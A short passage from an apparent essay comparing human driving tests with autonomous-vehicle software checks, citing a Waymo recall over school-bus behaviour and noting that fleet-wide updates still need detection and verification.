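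The consequences of a mistaken pass differ too. A driver who misunderstands the law on school buses endangers children on a few roads, while the software Waymo recalled in December 2025 was in 3,067 vehicles. A company can also correct all its cars with one update, which a driving school can't do for its former pupils, but someone must first notice the fault and then check that the update worked.
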